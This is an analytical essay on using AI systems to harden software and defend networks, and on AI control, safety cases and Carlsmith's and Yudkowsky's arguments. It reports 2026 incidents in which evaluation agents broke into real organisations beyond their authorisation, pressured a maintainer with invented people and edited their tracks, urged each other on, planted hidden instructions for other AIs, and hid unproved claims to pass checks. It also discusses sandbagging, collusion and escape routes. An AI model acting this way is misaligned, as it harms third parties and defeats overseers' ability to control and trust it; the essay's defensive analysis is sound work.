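A proof about the hospital's software doesn't limit this harm. Suppose engineers have proved that only an administrator can delete patient records. If the hospital gives the AI an administrator's account, the AI can delete every record and the proof will still hold. Similarly, the seL4 kernel provably enforces its access rules, but those rules may give the AI too much power.

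A proof about the software that confines the AI could help, but someone would still have to decide what the AI may do. The right decision often depends on circumstances outside the computer. For example, isolating an infected machine is usually right, but not when a surgeon is using it to look at a scan.

### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for further systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three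 days before an internal alert led OpenAI to discover what the agents had done. An August article in Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to their test, although nobody had told them to attack it. Many of them were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but carried on for days because they misunderstood the scoring. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but that the goal was a solution. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face in July as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

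OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed a break-in.

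The models had instructions to attack fictional companies and believed they had no internet access, because Anthropic had told them so. They reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the target was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
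| Internal research model, the newest | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic sees some reason for optimism in the newest model's behaviour but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. Even this model had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one of them.

Deception was more prominent in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific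 American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that this was not an escape, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

Other developers have had similar problems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a break-in by Meta's Muse, reported on 5 August, and three by Google's Gemini, which Google disclosed on 18 September. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, none of the break-ins had led to significant consequences by the end of November.

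### Test agents and hired defenders

These agents were being tested on attack tasks, some of which may have been impossible, and the developers or testers had turned off safeguards that customers' versions normally have. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. The incidents therefore show what capable agents can do, but not how often a supervised agent doing defensive work would misbehave.

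The numbers vary too much to give even a rough rate. Claude broke into real systems in about 1 in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, while Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI (21 per cent). Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts, and the tests differed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

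A hospital could learn more by trying out a defender under close supervision, but it would need a long trial. If the AI worked 1,000 eight-hour shifts without misbehaving, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of shifts. At three shifts a day, that rate could still mean about three incidents a year. The calculation also holds only if the AI behaves the same way after the trial, and a dishonest AI might not.

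Some of the weaknesses behind the incidents would also matter when AI agents are used for defence. An agent may face a problem that it has no permitted way to solve, such as an infection that keeps returning from a supplier's computer. In July, OpenAI described a model that often kept trying when it met restrictions, whereas earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. A defensive agent that behaved this way might break into the supplier's computer to remove the infection.

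An agent can also do damage without breaking into anything. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that it went down. A defending agent that overloaded a hospital's records system could delay treatment.

A defender might also follow instructions from the wrong source. At OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, and another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. In AISI's tests, an agent tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. A defender also has to read text that attackers wrote, because logs often record whatever a visitor typed, so an intruder could put an order to the AI in a false username.

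The closest comparison to a hired defender may be the AI that OpenAI's staff use on the company's own systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November safety policy, says staff can give these models access to the internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that this access raises the risk, and says it then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. Relying on alignment makes the circularity objection stronger for live access than for proofs, since a proof checker works whether or not the AI is aligned.

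### When developers pause their models

The incidents also interrupted the supply of AI labour. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs remained on hold, but smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions the July attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

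OpenAI stopped a longer list of activities after 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and internal use of its most capable models. Both resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had by then barred internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

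OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". This ability is probably what matters most in an AI with an administrator's account.

In early December 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's released models are available, but their next generation is uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Neither company has announced a general halt. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough. Rojas (2026),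 in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that customers can still use the current models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) cites employees of both companies who say that some unreleased models are harder to control and may never reach the public.

A hardening plan that works with today's models can go ahead, but one that needs much stronger models has no reliable start date. Any plan that depends on a particular model stops if the developer withdraws it. An 11-day interruption would only delay a proof, but it would leave a hospital unguarded if the hospital relied on the model to watch its network. Attackers might be able to continue with other models, because OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. A hospital therefore needs a substitute, such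 as an older model or staff who can do the work, and it should practise switching over.

Pauses can also free AI labour for hardening. While OpenAI's training was suspended, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. They found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool that Bun and other web software depend on. Brotli's programmers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI reported the flaw. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is using Claude to help replace software from outside suppliers. Most of this work protects the AI developers themselves, although everyone who installs the new version of Brotli benefits.

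### The case for giving AI access anyway

Keeping AI out of live systems has risks too. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes in POWER that AI can discover and exploit a vulnerability within 15 minutes, while companies that run critical infrastructure take months to discover and recover from an attack. If a defender has to wake an engineer and wait for approval, the attack may be over before the engineer has logged in. Existing monitoring can also miss an intruder completely, as it did at the organisations that failed to notice Claude.

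Supervising the defender involves a similar race. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding suspicious activity, and that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model within 35 seconds of being ordered to, but that excludes the time somebody needs to recognise the problem and give the order. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs before the July attack. A dishonest defender might need less time than an outside attacker because it already has credentials.

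An alternative is to limit in advance how much damage the defender can do. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 office computers. A program that the AI can't change could let the AI isolate up to five of them at a time, and reconnect each one after 30 minutes unless a person confirms the isolation. It would block any attempt to isolate equipment that patients depend on. If isolation were the AI's only power, the worst it could do by acting would be to keep five office computers offline, though it might choose the security team's. The program could be short enough to verify, and these limits would hold even if the AI were hostile.

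With this limit, the AI couldn't contain an infection that had already reached 50 computers. Raising the limit to 50 would let it respond, but would also let a dishonest AI cause ten times as much disruption. The hospital can choose the limit by asking how many computers its staff could manage without for half an hour.

### Using copies and read-only access

Defenders can do much of their work without the power to change a live system. Searching source code for flaws, as in Project Glasswing, doesn't require access to one. Simonovich recommends faster patching, practice attacks, inventories of equipment, network monitoring and regular backups, and an AI can do much of this on copies of the systems or with read-only access.

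| Task | Access the AI needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a patch causes problems | A copy of the system with invented data | It approves a bad patch |
| Carry out practice attacks | A copy with no outside connection | It leaves a weakness out of its report |
| Check that a backup works | The restored backup on an isolated machine | It misses damage to the backup |
| List machines and software | Read-only records | It leaves out a vulnerable machine |
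| Watch for intruders | A read-only feed of logs | It keeps quiet about an attack |
| Isolate a machine | Authority over the live network | It cuts off a machine that people need |
| Install a patch | Authority over the live machine | It installs something harmful |

A copy is safe only if it is separate from everything else. Anthropic wrongly thought its tests had no internet access, and the models also treated them as offline. An operator should therefore try to reach outside systems from the copy before giving the AI access to it. AISI now plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Copying a hospital's booking system is fairly easy, but a copy of a power station's controls also needs a simulation of the turbines. A patch that works in the simulation may still fail on the real equipment.

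Read-only access also has risks, because logs may contain passwords or patients' names. The hospital can remove these first and send the logs through a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so the AI cannot use the connection to change anything on the hospital's network. If an attacker hides instructions in the logs, they could make an AI with authority over live systems shut machines down, but the worst they could make a read-only AI do is mislead the staff, for example by staying silent or raising false alarms.

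An AI monitor that raises no alarm may be sandbagging. To test for this, staff can stage harmless intrusions without telling the AI and count how many it reports. Like planted flaws, staged intrusions will reveal a careless monitor but not necessarily a dishonest one, so a second monitor from another developer would also help.

An operator can also replace some of the AI's live monitoring with rules that people check beforehand. The AI could study old logs and write rules for detecting intruders, such as "disable an account that opens 500 patient records in ten minutes". Engineers would test each rule on recorded activity to see whether it would have locked out a doctor during an emergency. Ordinary software would then apply the approved rules within seconds, and would keep working if the developer paused the model.

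Such rules miss attacks that nobody foresaw. In those cases, an AI with read-only access can still work out which machines are affected and prepare the commands to isolate them, so the engineer on call can check a short list instead of starting an investigation. That check may take longer than 15 minutes in the middle of the night, so an operator who won't let AI act on live systems needs enough staff to keep somebody awake.

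## Joe Carlsmith's case for using AI labour, and whether supervision is enough

What Carlsmith calls option control makes harmful acts impossible or unlikely to succeed, whatever the AI's aims, for example by limiting how many computers an AI defender can disconnect. Motivation control instead gives the AI aims that keep it from attempting harm. The circularity objection is a problem for people who need AI labour before they have achieved motivation control. Carlsmith thinks they should use the labour anyway while AI is still weak enough to contain, but he doesn't expect option control to work indefinitely.

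### The case for using AI labour

Carlsmith begins with a feedback loop in which AI developers use AI to build better AI, which then helps them build the next generation faster. If this continues, they may build systems that nobody can control. A second loop could prevent this. People would use AI they can already handle safely to make more capable AI safe to use, and the more capable AI would then do better safety work. The safety loop could outpace the first loop or restrain it, for example by helping governments check that nobody is breaking an agreement to pause.

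Hardening is part of the safety loop. Carlsmith thinks it could radically improve security throughout the world if AI labour can verify enough code. But he also mentions that some proposals for preventing an AI race depend on rivals being able to sabotage each other's projects with cyberattacks, which better security would make harder.

Critics think this plan gets the order wrong. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that "we first need to achieve alignment" before we can use AI safely and effectively. This is the circularity objection applied to alignment research, which Carlsmith considers the most important use of AI labour. He replies that AI labour is the most powerful and most dangerous tool available, and that it would be foolish to give it up without a serious attempt. That justifies trying, but whether trying is safe depends on how capable the AI is.

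Hardening should be easier to hand over to AIs than alignment research, because more of the work can be checked. A commenter on the essay asks how people would know if an AI's theory of how minds work was subtly wrong. No proof kernel (a small, trusted program that checks formal proofs) exists for such a theory, but a kernel can check much of the work on software.

### When AI is useful but still containable

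The plan depends on a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly improve safety but can't disempower humanity. Carlsmith defines the upper limit by the safeguards around the AI as well as its abilities, so better safeguards widen the range. The same model might be in the sweet spot on an isolated machine but beyond it with free access to the internet. Beyond the sweet spot, people would have to rely on AI choosing not to disempower humanity.

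Carlsmith suggests that if the world can slow AI development only for a limited time, it should do so in the sweet spot, when AI can do much of the safety work but can't yet overpower people. But he acknowledges that earlier pauses might make later ones easier, because governments and companies would get practice. He also says that people who race ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment invite scepticism.

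There may be no sweet spot, AI may pass through it too quickly, or people may fail to get useful work out of the AI while it lasts. For hardening, the first worry looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Agents have written most of the proofs for Signal and SymCrypt, so AI is already useful for this work, and there is no public evidence that the models involved could disempower humanity. The break-ins of 2026 show that developers contained some models badly, but breaking into a few companies is much easier than disempowering humanity. It is harder to tell how close AI is to the upper limit of the sweet spot, because a model that deliberately did badly on tests of its abilities would make the sweet spot look wider than it is.

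### Whether hardening needs superhuman help

In his second essay, Carlsmith is more pessimistic about AI far beyond human ability. Such an AI might use strategies that people couldn't have thought of, or couldn't recognise as harmful while the AI was carrying them out. He argues that defenders would need superhuman labour of their own to block these strategies, either by foreseeing them or by noticing them in progress. He calls it "extremely dicey" to get that labour from an AI that might be colluding with the attacker.

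Matching the attacker's ability might not be enough either. Carlsmith gives the example of two equally skilled robbers, one guarding a painting and the other trying to steal it. The guard could have planned any one of the possible thefts, but there may be far too many to block in advance.

For software, a proof removes much of this disadvantage because it also covers attacks that nobody has listed. Carlsmith makes an exception for cases where defence has a significant advantage over attack, and proofs provide such an advantage when the specification is right and the machine behaves as the proof assumes.

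Most of the labour that proofs require is also superhuman only in quantity. The 230,000 person-years calculated from the seL4 project are more than the world's experts can supply, but human experts did the seL4 work itself. Defenders need superhuman insight for other questions, such as which physical effects in a chip could leak a key, or how an AI might talk an administrator into handing over a password. If nobody knows about an effect, the specification will leave it out, and the proof will still be valid but won't cover it. So defenders would need superhuman help most when deciding what to specify, where the answer would also be hardest to check.

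Carlsmith hopes to get this help by bootstrapping. People would combine their own work with that of several weaker or more specialised AI systems to supervise a more capable one. To check a draft specification, one AI could search for missing requirements and another could build a program that meets the draft but does something harmful. People can judge such a program without trusting the AI that built it, at least if they can understand the harm once they see it.

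### How his objections apply to hardening

Carlsmith lists three fundamental objections to his own plan. People may be unable to evaluate the AI's work well enough to get what they want. An AI that seeks power may sabotage safety work in particular. And an AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to disempower humanity.

As explained earlier, evaluation is a minor problem for proofs but a serious one for specifications and for searches that report no flaws.

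An AI that sabotages selectively would do excellent work elsewhere. It might write a flawless game but leave a weakness in a firewall. Defenders could look for this by giving separate copies of a model the same faulty code, telling some that it is part of a game and others that it is part of a power station's controls. If the copies consistently reported fewer flaws in the power station's code, that would be evidence of sabotage. Equal results would be much weaker evidence that the model is honest, since a capable model might recognise the test.

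Concealing what the work is for would also help. An AI can prove that a function never reads past the end of a list without knowing that the list contains passwords. Concealment is less practical when the AI is searching for flaws, because it often has to know what a program is for to recognise that the program does the wrong thing.

The essay's practical objections are that AI may gain the abilities needed for safety work too late, that there may be too little time to use them, and that companies and governments may not invest enough. Lateness seems less of a worry for hardening than for alignment research, because an AI that programs well helps AI developers and defenders at about the same time.

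Lack of time is a bigger problem. Maintainers need years to patch the flaws already reported to them, and delaying Anthropic's next training run by two months wouldn't help volunteers read patches faster. A government could afford the AI labour, but people to review the specifications and patches are scarcer, so extra money would probably do more good if it were spent on reviewers.

Carlsmith adds in a footnote that delegation can do harm even if the AI is honest, because people come to understand less of what they depend on. The port of Bun, for example, left its maintainers with a million lines of code they had not written. If the AI became unavailable, they would have to learn their own program before they could safely change it.

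In the comments on the essay, a reader called John objected that these categories describe what people argue about rather than how such projects would fail. Carlsmith conceded that the essay might focus too much on the existing debate, and asked what it was missing. The hardening projects suggest it was missing the problem of deciding what a program should guarantee. This was much of the difficulty in those projects, and it would be hard even with an honest AI and plenty of time. Some of the projects' failures did fit Carlsmith's categories, such as when an agent hid unproved claims to get a passing result.

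John also questioned the picture of a single developer whose AI is either within or beyond a safe range, since humanity's survival depends on every developer. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed this in an earlier essay and had simplified on purpose. The point matters a lot for hardening, because one developer's models may still be in the sweet spot when a careless rival's have left it. Hardening protects against the rival's models too, but the rival's progress then determines how much time there is for it.

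### Yudkowsky's objection and small tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks there is no useful range at all. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* sets out his argument, which has four main steps:

1. Within about two years of the first group, several others will be able to build an AI that could destroy the world.
2. So it isn't enough to build a weak, safe AI. Somebody has to use AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.
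3. An AI powerful enough to do that would be dangerous unless it were aligned.
4. People couldn't make it safe by checking its plans, because the plans would rely on things that only the AI understood.

He illustrates the second step with an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, though he says he doesn't advocate this. He argues that no such plan could be both strong enough to work and simple enough for people to check.

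People can divide hardening into many small tasks. For example, one copy of a model might receive a single function and a statement to prove about it, with no internet access or contact with other copies. The result would go to a checker, and the copy would then be deleted.

The fourth step fails for such tasks. Yudkowsky reasons that if people can foresee all the consequences of an AI's actions, the AI must be weaker than they are in that field. This is plausible for a plan that involves factories and governments, but people can check a proof without foreseeing anything, however capable its author is.

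Small tasks only partly answer the third step, because the AI doing them may still be powerful. Yudkowsky writes that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, since the skill is the same. Likewise, a model that can find a flaw to repair it can also exploit it. Small tasks help by giving the model less access and fewer opportunities, but they stop helping if copies of the model can communicate, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

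The MIRI essay also warns against using AI systems to check each other. In its example, an AI that secretly wants to make as many staples as possible designs a tiny machine, and the AI that checks the design secretly wants paperclips. If the designer can credibly promise the checker half of everything, the checker will approve a harmful design. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences couldn't verify a promise of this kind, so the example applies to much more capable systems than today's. An AI can't bargain with a proof kernel, but defenders can't so easily rule out a bargain with an AI that reviews specifications.

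Splitting up the work also creates an opening for sabotage, because somebody has to decide how the pieces fit together. Suppose one module receives names from strangers and another stores them, and each is written on the assumption that the other rejects names that are too long. Each module meets its own specification, but together they let an attacker overwrite memory. A proof about the whole program would expose the mismatch, whereas separate reviews of the two modules might not. An untrusted AI should therefore not divide up the work unless somebody proves that the pieces combine correctly.

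Yudkowsky's objection remains strong at the second step. Secure software wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. In his example of an attack, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that turns them into proteins, then bribes or persuades someone to mix them, none of which requires breaking into a computer. Carlsmith replies that safety doesn't require one decisive act, because many people making many smaller improvements could have the same effect. Small improvements add up in software. But an attacker who can't get in through software may try another route, so the same approach would also have to work in biology and against manipulation, where nobody has anything like a proof kernel.

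According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders held in early 2024 that humanity should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people instead of relying on AI labour. He expects this approach to take a long time and to require a sustained pause in AI development. Defenders would still have to secure their computers in the meantime.

### How much trust each job demands

Even if hardening can't save the world by itself, defenders need to know which jobs they can safely give to an untrusted AI. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, provide a useful scale. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. They divide the arguments a developer could use into four kinds:

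- **Inability:** the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the AI couldn't cause one with the existing safeguards in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** the AI could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers, at least as credible as human decision-makers, judge that the system is safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more capable. People have to trust the AI more at each step. To argue inability, testers choose tasks that a harmful plan would require, train the model on them, and show that it still fails. To argue control, they must show that the model can't get past the safeguards even if it tries its best to. An argument from trustworthiness assumes that the AI will keep behaving well outside the tests, which would be wrong if it was only waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave.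 An argument from deference also relies on the AI's judgement.

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), only inability arguments had relatively well-established methods. Since then, several leading models have broken into real organisations, so their developers can no longer argue that the models are unable to do so. Defenders who use these models for hardening work must therefore start with control arguments.

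They wrote for developers who are deciding whether to deploy a system, but the same scale can rank the jobs in hardening:

| Job | Argument it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prove code against a specification that people have approved | Control | An invalid proof won't pass a sound checker |
| Translate a program and prove that the two versions match | Control | The old program serves as the specification |
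| Translate a program and only test it | Trustworthiness | Tests can miss a deliberate flaw |
| Search for flaws | Trustworthiness | A clean report may be incomplete |
| Draft a specification that people can judge | Control | People can add what is missing |
| Write a specification that people can't judge | Deference | They have only the AI's word that it is adequate |
| Isolate a few office computers | Control | A fixed program limits the damage |
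| Run a network with an administrator's account | Trustworthiness | The AI could do almost anything |

The same kind of work can fall at different levels, depending on how people arrange it. A hospital that can't justify trusting an AI with an administrator's account can still let it isolate five computers. A defender can also choose the weakest model that can do the job. If an older model can write the proofs but can't break out of its machine, an inability argument may be enough.

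However, a safety case is about harm, so it can be sound even if the AI does useless work. The table puts the search for flaws under trustworthiness because limiting an AI's access would not make it report every flaw it found.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators hear a "risk case" alongside each safety case, as in a trial. Independent experts would try to show that the system is dangerous. Owners could check specifications in a similar way by paying a second team for each important requirement it finds that the first team left out.

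### What AI control involves

Much of the table depends on control, which involves limiting the AI's access, having more trustworthy people or systems monitor its work, and testing the safeguards by having somebody try to beat them. Carlsmith calls labour trusted if one can assume that it isn't scheming against the people it works for. He counts humans and very weak AI systems as trusted, but not another copy of the model being supervised.

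Carlsmith shows why checking only a sample of the work, to save scarce trusted labour, fails against rare sabotage. If an AI needs five harmful actions to escape and people check one action in 1,000, there is a 99.5 per cent chance (0.999⁵) that they check none of the five. Sampling code for review has the same weakness. If an AI sabotaged 100 modules out of 100,000 and people reviewed a random 100, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that they never saw a sabotaged one. A proof checker avoids the problem because it takes so little compute that people can run it on everything.

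Where no such checker exists, defenders may have to use untrusted AI as reviewers. Carlsmith, drawing on other researchers, argues that it is easier to test whether a reviewer is colluding than whether a worker is sabotaging. A dishonest worker can choose to plant flaws only rarely, so it will probably pass any test. But a reviewer helping that worker has to approve every real act of sabotage, or the worker will be caught. If testers mix in fake sabotage that the reviewer can't tell from the real kind, it must either approve the fakes and fail the test, or flag the real sabotage too. The test works only if the fakes are convincing, and convincing fakes are harder to make as reviewers become more capable.

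Another reader of Carlsmith's first essay proposed measuring how much weaker an AI can be than the one it supervises. If a small defending model could beat an attacker 1,000 times its size, a chain of defenders, each ten times larger than the last, might make even a misaligned AI safe to use. Checking proofs doesn't require such a chain, but the measurement would be useful for code review and network monitoring.

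Carlsmith finds it comparatively unrealistic that an AI patching a laboratory's computers in Indonesia would conspire directly with a superintelligence on OpenAI's servers. But the two wouldn't have to communicate, because the superintelligence could search the laboratory's software and find a flaw the first AI had left there. A criminal or an honest security researcher could find it too, which makes the flaw less useful to the AI but doesn't make the laboratory any safer.

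People could also give AI a reason to cooperate. Carlsmith suggests rewarding an AI for reporting sabotage or collusion, but only when people can verify the evidence. A flaw that people can reproduce is good evidence. An AI might plant flaws to get rewarded for reporting them, so the reward should cover only flaws in other workers' code, preferably code written by a different model. The AI also has to believe that it will get the reward. Carlsmith points out that experimenters have sometimes made false offers to AI systems, which gives an AI reason to doubt new ones.

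### How many planted flaws would survive

Imperfect control can still be useful, but small failure rates matter at this scale. Suppose AI hardens 100,000 modules and sabotages 100 of them (0.1 per cent), planting one flaw in each. If reviewers catch 99 per cent of the planted flaws, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If reviewers catch 99.9 per cent, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

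These figures assume that reviewers are equally likely to catch every flaw, and that missing one doesn't make them more likely to miss another. The second assumption is too optimistic if all the reviewers have the same blind spot. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the saboteur gets flaws through by exploiting a shared blind spot, the chance that reviewers catch every flaw can't be higher than 95 per cent, however good they otherwise are.

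| Planted flaws caught | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives | With a 5% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 35% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 86% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 94% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 95% |

The averages in the second column leave out the blind spot. The inputs are all invented. Nobody knows how often a dishonest AI would plant flaws, and the 5 per cent could easily be too low for reviewers that all run on one model. The calculation still shows that going from 99 to 99.9 per cent helps enormously. After that, extra reviewers of the same kind add little, and defenders should spend their money on different models, different tools and people.

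Mediocre reviewers can together catch 99.9 per cent of flaws if they are independent. Three who each catch 90 per cent would together miss only one flaw in 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that they achieve this, testers would have to plant about 3,000 flaws and see the reviewers catch every one. Even then, the result would hold only for the kinds of flaws that the testers thought of, whereas a saboteur would choose the kind that it expected reviewers to miss.

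The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that work continues after reviewers discover sabotage. An AI that plants 100 flaws when reviewers catch 99 per cent will almost certainly be caught. If reviewers finish checking each module before the AI starts the next, and stop using the AI as soon as they catch a planted flaw, a flaw survives only if they miss the first one. The chance of that is 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the work continues. If many copies work at once, more flaws could get in before anyone stops the work, but holding back each batch until it has been reviewed would limit the damage.

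To do this, reviewers have to recognise sabotage, and a good saboteur would make its flaws look like ordinary mistakes. Suppose honest errors leave flaws in another 2 per cent of the modules. Reviewers would then face 2,000 honest flaws along with the 100 planted ones, and couldn't dismiss the AI every time they found one. If they caught 99 per cent of each kind, 20 honest flaws and one planted flaw would remain. A hostile AI searching the finished code could use the honest flaws, so it would have little need for a saboteur. Better checking is therefore worthwhile even if the AI workers are completely honest.

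A surviving flaw also matters less if an attacker needs more than one. Suppose the modules protect systems in pairs, and an intruder has to get past both. A saboteur that knew this would put its 100 flaws in 50 complete pairs. If reviewers miss 1 per cent of flaws independently, both flaws in a given pair survive one time in 10,000, and the chance that any of the 50 pairs fails is about 0.5 per cent. Reviewers with the shared blind spot would still miss both flaws, so the two modules should have different reviewers.

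Proofs change these numbers more than extra reviewers can. A sound checker catches every flaw that violates the specification. The remaining risks are a bug in the checker or a gap in the specification, which both act like a shared blind spot because they can affect every module at once. Second checkers and independently written specifications would reduce these risks.

### Where supervision runs out

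With current models, AI control is probably enough for writing proofs, as long as the AI works on an isolated machine and people have approved the specification. It is also enough for narrow actions on live systems if a fixed program limits the damage. It can reduce the risk in code review and translation but not remove it. For open-ended searches and broad authority over a network, defenders would need good evidence that the AI is trustworthy, which control can't provide.

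Stress-testing can show whether an arrangement belongs in the safe group. Carlsmith suggests testing an escape route one step at a time. If an AI would have to complete five steps to copy itself out of a company, testers can let it try each step separately, so that success at one doesn't let it out. But the attackers must be as capable as the AI that people are worried about, and must try their hardest. Even then, one attacker's failure doesn't show that an equally capable AI would fail too, since it may think of a different approach.

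Carlsmith wants reliance on option control to be temporary, because supervision becomes harder as AI becomes more capable, and safeguards that work on an AI in 2026 may not work on its successor. Verified code lasts better, because a proof doesn't depend on how capable the attacker is. That is a reason to use the sweet spot for proofs first, and to keep AI out of jobs that require trust until people have better grounds for trusting it.
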